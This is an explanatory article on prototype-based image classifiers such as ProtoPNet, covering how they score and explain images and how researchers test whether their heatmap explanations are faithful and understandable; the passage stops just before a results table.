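# Measuring whether the explanations of prototype-based image classifiers are faithful and understandable

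## How a prototype-based image classifier decides and explains

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing regions of the image with examples learned during training. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, it returns a species name and pairs of pictures, such as the bird's head beside the head of a woodpecker from the training set, with a number for how strongly each pair matches. Most other methods of explaining image classifiers are post hoc, which means a separate procedure examines a finished network and estimates which pixels mattered. In a prototype-based classifier, the comparisons are part of the calculation that determines the class, so its proponents call it interpretable by design.

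*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known classifier of this kind, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), and was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. Many variants followed, known collectively as part-prototype networks. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on these networks and named the quality and number of the learned prototypes as the main open problem. An explanation from such a network may accurately describe what the network computed without making sense to a person, and the reverse is also possible.

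Most of the evidence comes from photographs of birds. CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which Wah, Branson and colleagues introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, contains 11,788 images from Flickr of 200 bird species, about 60 per species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, drew a box around each bird and marked the pixel location and visibility of 15 body parts. Five workers labelled the parts in each image, and the dataset records the median of their positions, so each part label is a single point. The label can be used to check whether a wing lies inside a given rectangle, but not to measure how much of the rectangle the wing fills.

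ProtoPNet trains only on species names, so the part labels can serve as an independent check on where its prototypes land. Chen and colleagues did use the bounding boxes to crop the photographs in their main experiments. On the cropped images, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 76.1 to 80.2 per cent, depending on the underlying network, and at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes. Caltech warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which such networks are usually first trained, so accuracy figures on CUB call for caution.

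### From image to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, which passes small filters over a picture in successive layers. This network, called the backbone, turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map, which is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each one. Dividing the image into the same grid gives each position a corresponding square of 32 by 32 pixels.

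A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten, so a network for CUB has 2,000. For every image the network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 positions, 98,000 comparisons in all, and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01/0.0101), or about 4.6, while a squared distance of 0.5 gives log(1.5/0.5001), or about 1.1. Two identical vectors give the maximum, about 9.2. Even a poor match gives a small positive value.

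Some later papers misprint this formula. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) and *This Looks Like That… Does it?* (2021) both leave out the squares. Anyone who recomputes a score without the squares will get a different result. For vectors 0.1 apart, it is 2.4 instead of 4.6. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps the squares and writes log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), which differs from the original only by a negligible ε in the numerator.

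The 49 similarities for one prototype make up its activation map. The network keeps only the largest value in this map, called the similarity score. The score therefore reflects the best match anywhere in the image, and it doesn't depend on where that match is or whether there are other good matches.

Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarity scores. Chen and colleagues worked through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, with these figures for the three matches they displayed for the correct species and for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

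| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, another part | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, full total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, strongest shown | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, next shown | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, weakest shown | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
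| **Red-cockaded, full total** | | | **16.886** |

With ε at 0.0001, the head's score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, compared with about 0.094 for the rival species' best match. The network then applies a softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities. The red-bellied species leads by 15.85 points, which makes it several million times as probable as the red-cockaded one.

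Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the class weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between that prototype and every other species. The training objective adds two terms to the usual penalty for misclassification. The cluster term pulls at least one patch of each image toward a prototype of the image's own species, and the separation term pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

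At this point a prototype is a vector that doesn't correspond to any picture. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature-map vector found in any training image of the same species. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. Under their bound for a simplified network with weights of 1 and 0, a class score can shift by at most m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a constant between 0 and 1 used in the conditions on how far the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, this limit is between 6.9 and 8.1 points, so the guarantee needs a lead of at least 13.9 points over the runner-up. Many correct predictions with a smaller lead may also survive projection, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

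The last step freezes everything except the class weights and refits those, with a penalty that drives the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero. Chen and colleagues added this penalty to discourage reasoning such as "this bird is species A because it does not resemble species B". Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original design does not impose that constraint. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* that refitting even makes some weights between a prototype and its own species negative, so that a strong match with the prototype counts against that species.

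Later networks still compare images with learned parts but change other steps. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree whose internal nodes each test whether one prototype is present. ProtoPool draws its prototypes from a pool that all classes share. According to *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), TesNet compares vectors by cosine similarity (the angle between them) and pushes the prototypes towards concepts that do not overlap. PIP-Net can abstain when it finds no confident match. ProtoPFormer uses prototypes with a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches and mixes information between them at every layer. ProtoViT also builds on a vision transformer, and assembles each prototype from several smaller patches. The choice of similarity measure seems to matter a good deal for accuracy. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for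 Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues) reports that cosine similarity improved accuracy in five architectures, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

### The heatmap and the box

The visualisation code turns the activation map into the heatmap shown to the user. It enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image by interpolating between grid positions, then overlays the result on the photograph in colour. The heatmap's 50,176 pixel values derive from only 49 numbers, so the smooth contours around a beak or a wing bar come from the interpolation and carry no finer detail than the grid.

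Chen and colleagues draw the box as the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. These top 5 per cent amount to about 2,500 pixels, more than twice the area of one grid square. If the high values fall in two separate places, the rectangle covers both and everything in between. The small crop that represents a prototype is made the same way, from the training image that supplied the prototype during projection. Sacha and colleagues give the cut-off as the 90th percentile, which keeps twice as many pixels, so boxes from different papers are not always comparable in size.

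The cut-off is relative to each map's own values, so every prototype receives a box in every image, even a prototype that matches nothing well. The user can judge the strength of a match only from the similarity score beside the box.

### Four claims in one picture

Anyone who accepts such a picture as the reason for a decision accepts four claims: that the training patch shown represents the prototype, that the marked region of the new image caused the score, that a person can see how the two regions are alike, and that the matches shown account for the decision. These claims depend on different evidence, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

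The design gives its firmest support to the claim that the patch stands for the prototype. After projection, the prototype is numerically identical to one feature-map vector from a training image, and refitting the class weights changes neither. The weak point is the step from vector to crop. Elhadri and colleagues object that a rectangular crop usually contains several visual concepts, and that the match does not specify whether colour, shape or texture produced it. A crop of a red head could reflect a prototype for redness, for a round outline, or for both. Prototypes may also represent background. Chen and colleagues prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, having found that such patches usually show background.

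The network computes a similarity score from one position in the 7 by 7 feature map. The causal claim about the marked region also assumes that this position corresponds to the pixels directly beneath it. The heatmap may mislead where this assumption fails, because a value deep in the network can depend on pixels well outside the box.

No term in the training objective rewards visual similarity. The misclassification penalty, the cluster term and the separation term all depend on species labels, so two patches can end up close together because they predict the same species, whether or not they look the same. Chen and colleagues reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They supported this with chosen examples but did not measure it, and Huang and colleagues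 criticize later networks for the same lack of measurement.

Adding up the points from the displayed matches is a partial check on whether they account for the decision. The three matches for the red-bellied woodpecker supply 16.929 of its 32.736 points, or 52 per cent. The rest comes from the species' seven other prototypes and from any weight left on the prototypes of other species. The three matches alone would beat the rival's full total by only 0.04 points, whereas the species' full total beats it by almost 16.

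A stricter test is whether the displayed matches would guarantee the same decision in any image that shared them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) defines explanations that meet this standard, and Soria and colleagues extend them to networks that do not use ordinary distance. The simplest procedure lists prototypes from the strongest match down. Every unlisted prototype must then score between zero and the weakest listed match, and the procedure stops once the same class wins whatever scores the unlisted prototypes take within that range.

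Suppose that the three woodpecker matches were the strongest in the whole network, and that each prototype had a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others. The matches would guarantee the red-bellied species 14.8 points. But the rival's ten unlisted prototypes could each score up to 3.890, or 38.9 in total, so three matches would be far too few to guarantee the prediction. Soria and colleagues note that the number of matches needed is unknown before the procedure runs, whereas ProtoPNet's original recommendation was to display a fixed number chosen in advance.

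## What faithfulness and plausibility mean, and how they come apart

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is an opinion piece about language systems, but its definitions apply equally well to image classifiers. Other authors call faithfulness "fidelity" or "transparency", and plausibility "persuasiveness".

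An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with an extra component that writes a sentence to justify each decision. Its developers train that component on justifications written by people, so its sentences will tend to sound reasonable, but nothing in the training makes them reflect what the model computed.

### One sparrow, four explanations

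*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a typical ProtoPNet explanation: a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a prototypical head of that species and its wing bars look like prototypical wing bars. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of the network, the sparrow scores 3.954 on its own species' head prototype and 1.447 on the Brewer's sparrow head prototype.

Suppose the bird sits in dry grass, and most training photographs of the species also show dry grass. The grass is then a confounder, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the bird. The score of 3.954 could come from the head or from the grass, and the box in the explanation could mark either one.

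| Source of the score | Box marks | Faithful | Plausible | Likely effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | Yes | Yes | Trusts the match, correctly |
| Grass | Grass | Yes | No | Finds the confounder |
| Grass | Head | No | Yes | Misses the confounder |
| Head | Grass | No | No | Looks for a fault that isn't there |

The user sees only the box, which looks the same on the head whether the head or the grass produced the score. People asked to rate the picture would therefore give the accurate explanation and the misleading one the same rating.

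Someone looking for faults in a network should want a faithful explanation, even if it looks absurd. An accurate box on the grass exposes a problem that the developers can fix before anyone uses the network on sparrows in snow. A misleading box on the grass wastes some time, but the developers can rule out the problem by covering the grass and seeing that the score barely changes. A misleading box on the head is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to check. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

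This failure also occurs in real classifiers. In one example from *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) painted over part of an image, but a classifier built on a vision transformer still credited that part with 99 per cent of its original evidence.

Evidence that prototype networks rely on background is more mixed. Chen and colleagues' pruning step removes suspected background prototypes from the calculation. Hiding them from the user while still using them in the calculation would make the explanations more plausible but less faithful. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, pruned ProtoPNet this way and saw its accuracy on CUB fall from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent. They inferred that the removed prototypes, presumably background ones, had played a significant role in classification. However, the fall is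 smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after. On NICO, a dataset of animals in varied surroundings, accuracy rose very slightly. The pruned network also highlighted about as much background as the original, so the pruning may have left many background prototypes in place.

### Testing faithfulness without asking people's opinion

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise an accurate explanation would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare the model's explanations against. Training a network to predict people's ratings doesn't solve this problem, because those ratings measure plausibility.

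They also reject tests that score explanations against human labels. Such labels reflect what people think the model should have done, but an explanation method has to work even when the model is wrong. On CUB, a comparison with the labelled bird parts would penalise the box on the grass even though it is accurate.

These objections don't rule out experiments on the model, or tests in which researchers know what an explanation should reveal because they planted it. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate these networks, and describes a study that added a yellow square to images and checked whether the prototypes revealed it. It recommends such tests on artificial data where researchers know in advance which features separate the classes. If a network classifies such data almost perfectly, it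 is fairly safe to assume that it uses those features.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful. This fits prototype networks badly. Two networks could agree on every photograph while one relies on heads and the other on wings, and accurate explanations of them ought to differ.
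- **A model reasons similarly about similar inputs.** An explanation is then suspect if it changes a great deal after a slight change to the image that leaves the prediction alone.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** Researchers can then erase the parts that an explanation ranks highest and expect the output to change, or erase the lowest-ranked parts and expect it to stay the same.

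The erasure test suits heatmaps well. Covering the marked region should lower the similarity score, and covering the rest of the image should leave it roughly unchanged. However, Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumption of independence, and they consider the criticism of it justified.

They also doubt that any explanation could pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information that will matter for some inputs. They would therefore grade faithfulness by degree instead of calling an explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful". The degree could differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. For example, a heatmap might be accurate for a large bird against the sky but unreliable for a small one among leaves, and an average score over both would not describe either case accurately.

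### The argument from built-in interpretability

Chen and colleagues contrasted ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods, which in their view do not explain how a network actually makes its decisions. ProtoPNet's explanations, they wrote, are "actually used during classification". The argument is still in use: *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) presents prototype networks as a response to the "inherent unfaithfulness" of post-hoc methods. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

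1. The network computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarity scores.
2. The explanation shown to the user consists of the quantities in that sum.
3. An explanation that consists of quantities the model used is faithful.
4. Therefore, the explanation is faithful.

The claim about the weighted sum is true by construction. Anyone who has all the similarity scores and weights can multiply each score by its weight and add the results to get the network's class score.

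The claim that the explanation consists of those quantities holds for the numbers but not for the pictures, because enlarging the activation map, colouring it and drawing a box all happen outside the calculation of the class score. Schlinge and colleagues replaced the enlarged map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a method that traces a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Such a change can move the highlighted region but leaves every class score unchanged. Because two different heatmaps can accompany the same calculation, the calculation can't guarantee that either is right. Schlinge and colleagues describe the visualisation method as post hoc.

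The training patch has a stronger connection to the calculation. Chen and colleagues wrote that it "naturally and faithfully becomes the prototype's visualization". Because of projection, the explanation at least identifies the right training image and position in its feature map. But when the network classifies a new photograph, it uses only the prototype's vector, not the picture. The crop's edges also come from a heatmap, so an error in the heatmap method affects the crop too.

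Without projection, even the displayed example's vector plays no part in the decision. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined text classifiers that illustrate each prototype with the nearest training example but never set the prototype equal to that example's vector. They tested two such models on two datasets and found a gap between every prototype and its example. As a remedy, they proposed projection, which makes the two equal. PIP-Net has no explicit prototype vectors, so it cannot guarantee such a match for the patches it displays.

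A model's use of a quantity also doesn't guarantee that the quantity is a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes when a language model combines information from a text. Some researchers considered these weights inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation.

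Nauta and Seifert agree with that standard, but they hold that a part-prototype network's reasoning is correct by design and that the visualisation is the only part of the explanation not guaranteed to be faithful. This is a large exception, because users need the pictures to understand the rest of the explanation. Without them, a user might learn that prototype 1,204 had a similarity score of 3.954 and a weight of 1.1, which would be accurate but wouldn't show which feature of the bird mattered.

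### Convincing people and helping them predict the model

A plausible explanation may not help people understand the model. Researchers often measure understanding as simulatability, which is how well a person who sees the explanation can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, the person sees the image and the explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will output for an altered image.

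The sparrow example shows why this differs from plausibility. A user may find the box on the head entirely convincing and still wrongly predict that the network would recognise the same bird in snow. With an accurate box on the grass, the user would have reason to expect a mistake. Nauta and Seifert cite experiments by Hase and Bansal on prototype models for text and tabular data, in which participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they performed in either kind of simulation.

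An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users who trusted the answers with sensible-looking highlights would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

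In that example, the user has to decide whether the model is right. Asking the user to predict the model's output tests more directly whether the explanation carries information about the model, but people can still succeed for trivial reasons. For example, ProtoPNet's full explanation includes the total points for each class, so a participant can predict the output by choosing the largest total without looking at the bird. A useful test therefore has to hide the totals.

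### The Co-12 properties

Nauta and Seifert organise their review around the Co-12 properties, twelve qualities of a good explanation whose names all begin with "Co". The list comes from an earlier, broader review of explanation methods. They sort the properties into three groups, content, presentation and user, which correspond roughly to the model, the display and the person.

| Concerns | Property | Question for a part-prototype network |
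|---|---|---|
| Model | Correctness | Does the explanation match what the network computed? |
| Model | Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour does it cover? |
| Model | Consistency | Does retraining from a different random start change the explanations? |
| Model | Continuity | Do slightly different images get similar explanations? |
| Model | Contrastivity | Do different classes get different explanations? |
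| Model | Covariate complexity | Does each prototype stand for one recognisable thing? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How many prototypes does the user have to look at? |
| Presentation | Composition | Would several patches per prototype, or a decision tree, be clearer? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does the explanation include reliable probabilities? |
| Person | Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
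| Person | Coherence | Does it agree with what the user already knows and believes? |
| Person | Controllability | Can the user change it, for example by disabling a prototype? |

Faithfulness appears in this list as correctness, and plausibility as coherence. Simulatability comes under completeness, because Nauta and Seifert include two questions there: whether the explanation covers the network's output, and whether it gives a person enough information to work out that output.

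The name "consistency" can be confusing. Huang and colleagues' consistency score measures whether a prototype lands on the same labelled body part in different images, and Schlinge and colleagues classify an adapted version of it under covariate complexity.

Covariate complexity is also hard to classify as a property of the model. Measuring it requires human judgements or human-made labels, and Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that the label-based measures are closely related to coherence. A prototype that represents a colour or texture no annotator labelled would score badly on these measures even if the network used it consistently.

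Nauta and Seifert regard part-prototype networks as contrastive by design and output-complete, meaning that the explanation fully accounts for the network's output. Schlinge and colleagues turned much of the framework into 22 metrics. To test the completeness of the visualisation, they add noise outside the marked box and measure how much the similarity score and the heatmap change. Their metrics cover five of the twelve properties, and none of those five is in the group that concerns the person.

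### Completeness against compactness

The explanation is complete by design only if the user sees the whole sum, and a display of a few prototypes leaves part of it out. Hase and colleagues measured how much was left out in their hierarchical version of ProtoPNet, which chooses between broad classes, such as animal and vehicle, before narrower ones. They gave it a photograph of a forklift, a kind of vehicle absent from its training data. It classified the forklift as a vehicle, and the strongest match was with a wheel. The four prototypes displayed supplied 74 per cent of the vehicle score.

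If the vehicle score were 10 points, the user would see where 7.4 of them came from. Those matches would be enough to win if the second-highest class scored 6 points, but if it scored 9, the result would also depend on prototypes that the user never sees.

The share also depends on how many prototypes the class has. Hase and colleagues gave each class eight, so any four would supply 50 per cent if they all contributed equally. For the woodpecker in Chen and colleagues' example, three prototypes out of ten supplied 52 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent expected from equal contributions. The forklift's higher figure therefore doesn't show that its display was better chosen.

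Choosing which prototypes to display is a further source of error. Koulogeorge and colleagues found that the text classifiers they examined picked the prototypes with the highest similarity and ignored the class weights. Hase and colleagues' explanation for a photograph of a revolver, which their network misclassified as an everyday object, illustrates the problem:

| Similarity score | Weight | Points for "everyday object" |
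|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 1.88 | 3.04 |
| 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| 1.50 | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| 1.28 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

If a display has room for only two prototypes, the two with the highest similarity scores would account for 4.51 points, while the two that contributed the most points would account for 5.42. The prototype that contributed 0.14 points hardly affected the decision, although its similarity score was not much lower than the others'.

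Koulogeorge and colleagues propose ranking prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight, and allowing only positive weights to make the ranking unambiguous. They tested these changes together with projection in three families of text classifier. Average performance rose by less than one point in two families and fell by 2.94 points in the third, so making explanations more faithful can reduce performance.

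Showing every prototype would avoid the selection problem, but the list might be very long. Schlinge and colleagues found that, for an average CUB image, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored above a tenth of that image's highest similarity score. They based their measures of prototype quality on the five strongest matches, because a real explanation shows only a few.

But the figure of 1,348 greatly overstates the length of a complete explanation for one species, because 99.3 per cent of the weights between prototypes and species in the same experiment were practically zero. The remaining 0.7 per cent come to 2,800 weights, an average of 14 for each of the 200 species. There was one negative weight for every four positive ones, so about three of the 14 would count against the species. A list of 14 rows would be enough to reproduce a typical species' score almost exactly, and a comparison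 with the runner-up would take about 28 rows.

An explanation with fewer prototypes is not always clearer. Nauta and Seifert describe a classifier that has to detect whether an image contains a sun or a dog. A single prototype that responds to both would be as compact as possible, but would leave the user unsure what it meant. Two prototypes, one for the sun and one for the dog, would be easier to understand.

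## Whether the heatmap marks the pixels behind the similarity score

Several methods can turn a similarity score into a heatmap, and they often mark different pixels for the same network and photograph. ProtoPNet enlarges the activation map, which is accurate only if each similarity value depends solely on the pixels in the matching part of the photograph.

In a convolutional network, other pixels contribute too. Each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer below, so the area that can affect one position, called its receptive field, grows with every layer. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) notes that a value in the last layers may depend on the entire image. ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it. ProtoTree differs from ProtoPNet only in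 discarding all but the highest similarity before it enlarges the map. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) reports that ProtoPool, ProtoPShare, TesNet and PIP-Net also enlarge the map.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to prove that the assumption can fail completely. The network has two layers, each with a 3 by 3 filter that contains a one in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first layer shifts the picture one step down and to the right. The second shifts it again and keeps every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid. Given a 3 by 3 picture with a one in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, the network outputs a grid with a one in the bottom-right corner. The enlarged map therefore marks the bottom right of the picture, although only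 the top-left pixel had any effect.

A trained network is unlikely to shift everything in one direction like this. The example shows that the assumption can fail, but only experiments can show how inaccurate the heatmaps of real networks are.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced PRP, the method that Schlinge and colleagues used in place of the enlarged map. It divides the similarity score among the parts of the network that produced it:

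1. The position with the strongest match receives the whole score, and the other 48 positions receive nothing.
2. PRP divides the score among the numbers in that position's feature vector, in proportion to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference from the prototype's corresponding number and ε is a small constant. With a score of 6 and two numbers whose squared differences are 0.01 and 0.03, the shares are about 4.5 and 1.5.
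3. Each unit passes its share down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two units contributed 2 and 1, a share of 4.5 splits into 3 and 1.5. Gautam and colleagues count only positive contributions, and use a separate rule for the last step to the pixels.

SmoothGrad times input uses each pixel's gradient, which is the rate at which the similarity score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The method averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph to make it more stable, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies.

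Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels. The Shapley value of pixel i is

ψᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of pixels that excludes i. Here n is the number of pixels, and f(S) is the network's output when a baseline value replaces every pixel outside S. This amounts to adding the pixels in every possible order and averaging the change in the output when pixel i is added.

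Suppose an image has only two regions, a head and some grass. The output is 0 with neither, 3 with the head alone, 0 with the grass alone and 4 with both. The head adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The grass adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to the full output of 4.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a photograph would involve far too many sets of pixels to evaluate. ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called DASP, which passes averages and variances through the network and treats the signals as independent. The mathematical guarantees of exact Shapley values may not hold for approximations. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this criticism of Deep Shap, a different approximation that applies Shapley values layer by layer.

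ProtoPFaith also requires changes to the network. Wolf and colleagues remove the logarithm, so that the class score depends directly on the distances, and restrict feature values to between 0 and 1. Their results therefore apply to a close variant of ProtoPNet.

### The axioms that the standard heatmap violates

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation method faithful only if it satisfies six axioms from earlier work:

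| Axiom | Requirement | Violation they identify in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A feature whose change alters the output gets a non-zero value | The box discards everything below the 95th percentile |
| Completeness | The values sum to the difference in output between two inputs | The map's values don't sum to the distance |
| Dummy | A feature with no effect gets zero | Irrelevant pixels can get high values |
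| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its values | The logarithm breaks the link between distances and class score |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with identical outputs for all inputs get identical values | None |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features get equal values | None |

The heatmap for the tiny network violates both dummy and completeness. The network outputs 1 for this picture and 0 for a blank one, so completeness requires the nine pixel values to sum to 1. Linear interpolation between the corners of the 2 by 2 map gives values that sum to 2.25. All of that total falls on pixels that had no effect on the output, and dummy requires those pixels to get 0.

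The linearity objection is weaker. It applies if the heatmap shows distances, but Chen and colleagues' heatmap shows similarities, and the class score is a weighted sum of those similarities.

The alternatives also fail this standard. Wolf and colleagues report that plain gradients violate sensitivity and layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind PRP, violates implementation invariance. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) also compares prototype networks on four of the axioms, but it attributes the prediction to positions in the feature map. A method could satisfy the axioms at that level and still go wrong when mapping those positions to pixels.

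### Deletion and insertion tests

Axioms give a verdict of pass or fail, while a deletion test measures how well a heatmap ranks the pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues ran theirs as follows:

1. Record the prototype's similarity score and the position of the best match.
2. Mask the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, starting with 0.1 per cent of the image.
3. Run the network again and read the similarity at the same position.
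4. Repeat in steps of 0.1 per cent, up to 2 per cent.
5. Plot the share of the original similarity that remains, and measure the area under the curve.

A lower area is better, because it means that masking the marked pixels removed more of the score. Here is an invented example with wider steps and an original similarity of 5:

| Pixels masked | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 (100%) | 5.0 (100%) |
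| 0.5% | 3.5 (70%) | 4.9 (98%) |
| 1% | 2.0 (40%) | 4.7 (94%) |
| 1.5% | 1.5 (30%) | 4.5 (90%) |
| 2% | 1.0 (20%) | 4.4 (88%) |
| **Area under the curve** | **100** | **188** |

If masking had no effect, the area would be 100 per cent times 2, or 200. Heatmap A marked pixels that affected the similarity score, while most of the pixels marked by heatmap B had little effect on it.

An insertion test works in the opposite direction. Gautam and colleagues started with a random image and gradually replaced its pixels with those of a real photograph, highest-ranked first. If the heatmap is good, the similarity should rise quickly. They averaged the results over 50 photographs of stop signs and added pixels in random order as a baseline. Both the similarity and the class score rose faster with PRP's ranking than with the enlarged map's.

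Wolf and colleagues ran a deletion test on the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype starts at zero. They measured how much this distance grew as they removed the highest-ranked pixels. On CUB, the size of the effect was 0.0004 for the standard heatmap and 3.72 for ProtoPFaith, a ratio of more than 8,000. The ratio was about 1,000 for photographs of dogs and 6,500 for chest X-rays. These ratios are large partly because the standard heatmap's effect was almost zero, so they are a poor guide to how much more a user would learn from ProtoPFaith.

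### The objection that altered images are unlike the training data

A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on masked ones, so the similarity score may fall because the mask disrupts the network, even if the hidden pixels did not matter.

Masking the same area for each heatmap reduces this problem, but the shape of the mask may also matter. An enlarged map tends to mask a solid block, while a pixel-level method can mask scattered spots, and scattered spots might disrupt the network more.

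Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the disruption by stopping at 2 per cent of the image. In a 224 by 224 image this is about 1,000 pixels, or roughly one square of the activation map's grid. This limit can leave out much of what a prototype responds to. When they extended the test to 10 per cent using PRP, similarity dropped sharply before 2 per cent for ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50 backbone, but only at around 7 per cent for ProtoTree prototypes.

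Another reply is to change the image less drastically. The CaBRNet library can alter only the marked region, for example by shifting its colours, and then only the rest of the image. But a colour shift would reveal little if the prototype responds mainly to shape.

Researchers have also filled the masked area with a generative model or added similarly altered examples to the training data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) argue in *FunnyBirds* that none of this earlier work made the training and test images match exactly.

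The objection applies more strongly to insertion tests, because they start from pure noise. Gautam and colleagues found two prototypes in one network that had high similarity scores even on noise. For such prototypes, a high score early in the test is not evidence that the heatmap marks the right pixels.

### The model-randomisation test

Another check changes the network instead of the photograph. The researcher draws a heatmap, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random ones, and draws the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it probably doesn't reflect what the network learned. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded a method called guided backpropagation from their comparison based on Adebayo and colleagues' earlier results from this test.

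A method can pass this test and still mark the wrong pixels. In Wolf and colleagues' tiny network, moving the 1 in each filter from the top-left corner to the centre moves the enlarged heatmap from the bottom right of the picture to the top left. The heatmap therefore depends on the weights, but with the original weights it marked the wrong corner.

### Sanity checks on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

Xu-Darme and colleagues applied their deletion test to networks trained on CUB and on Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet used cropped bird photographs, and ProtoTree used whole ones. In each cell below, the first number is for prototypes in their own training images and the second is for matches in test images:

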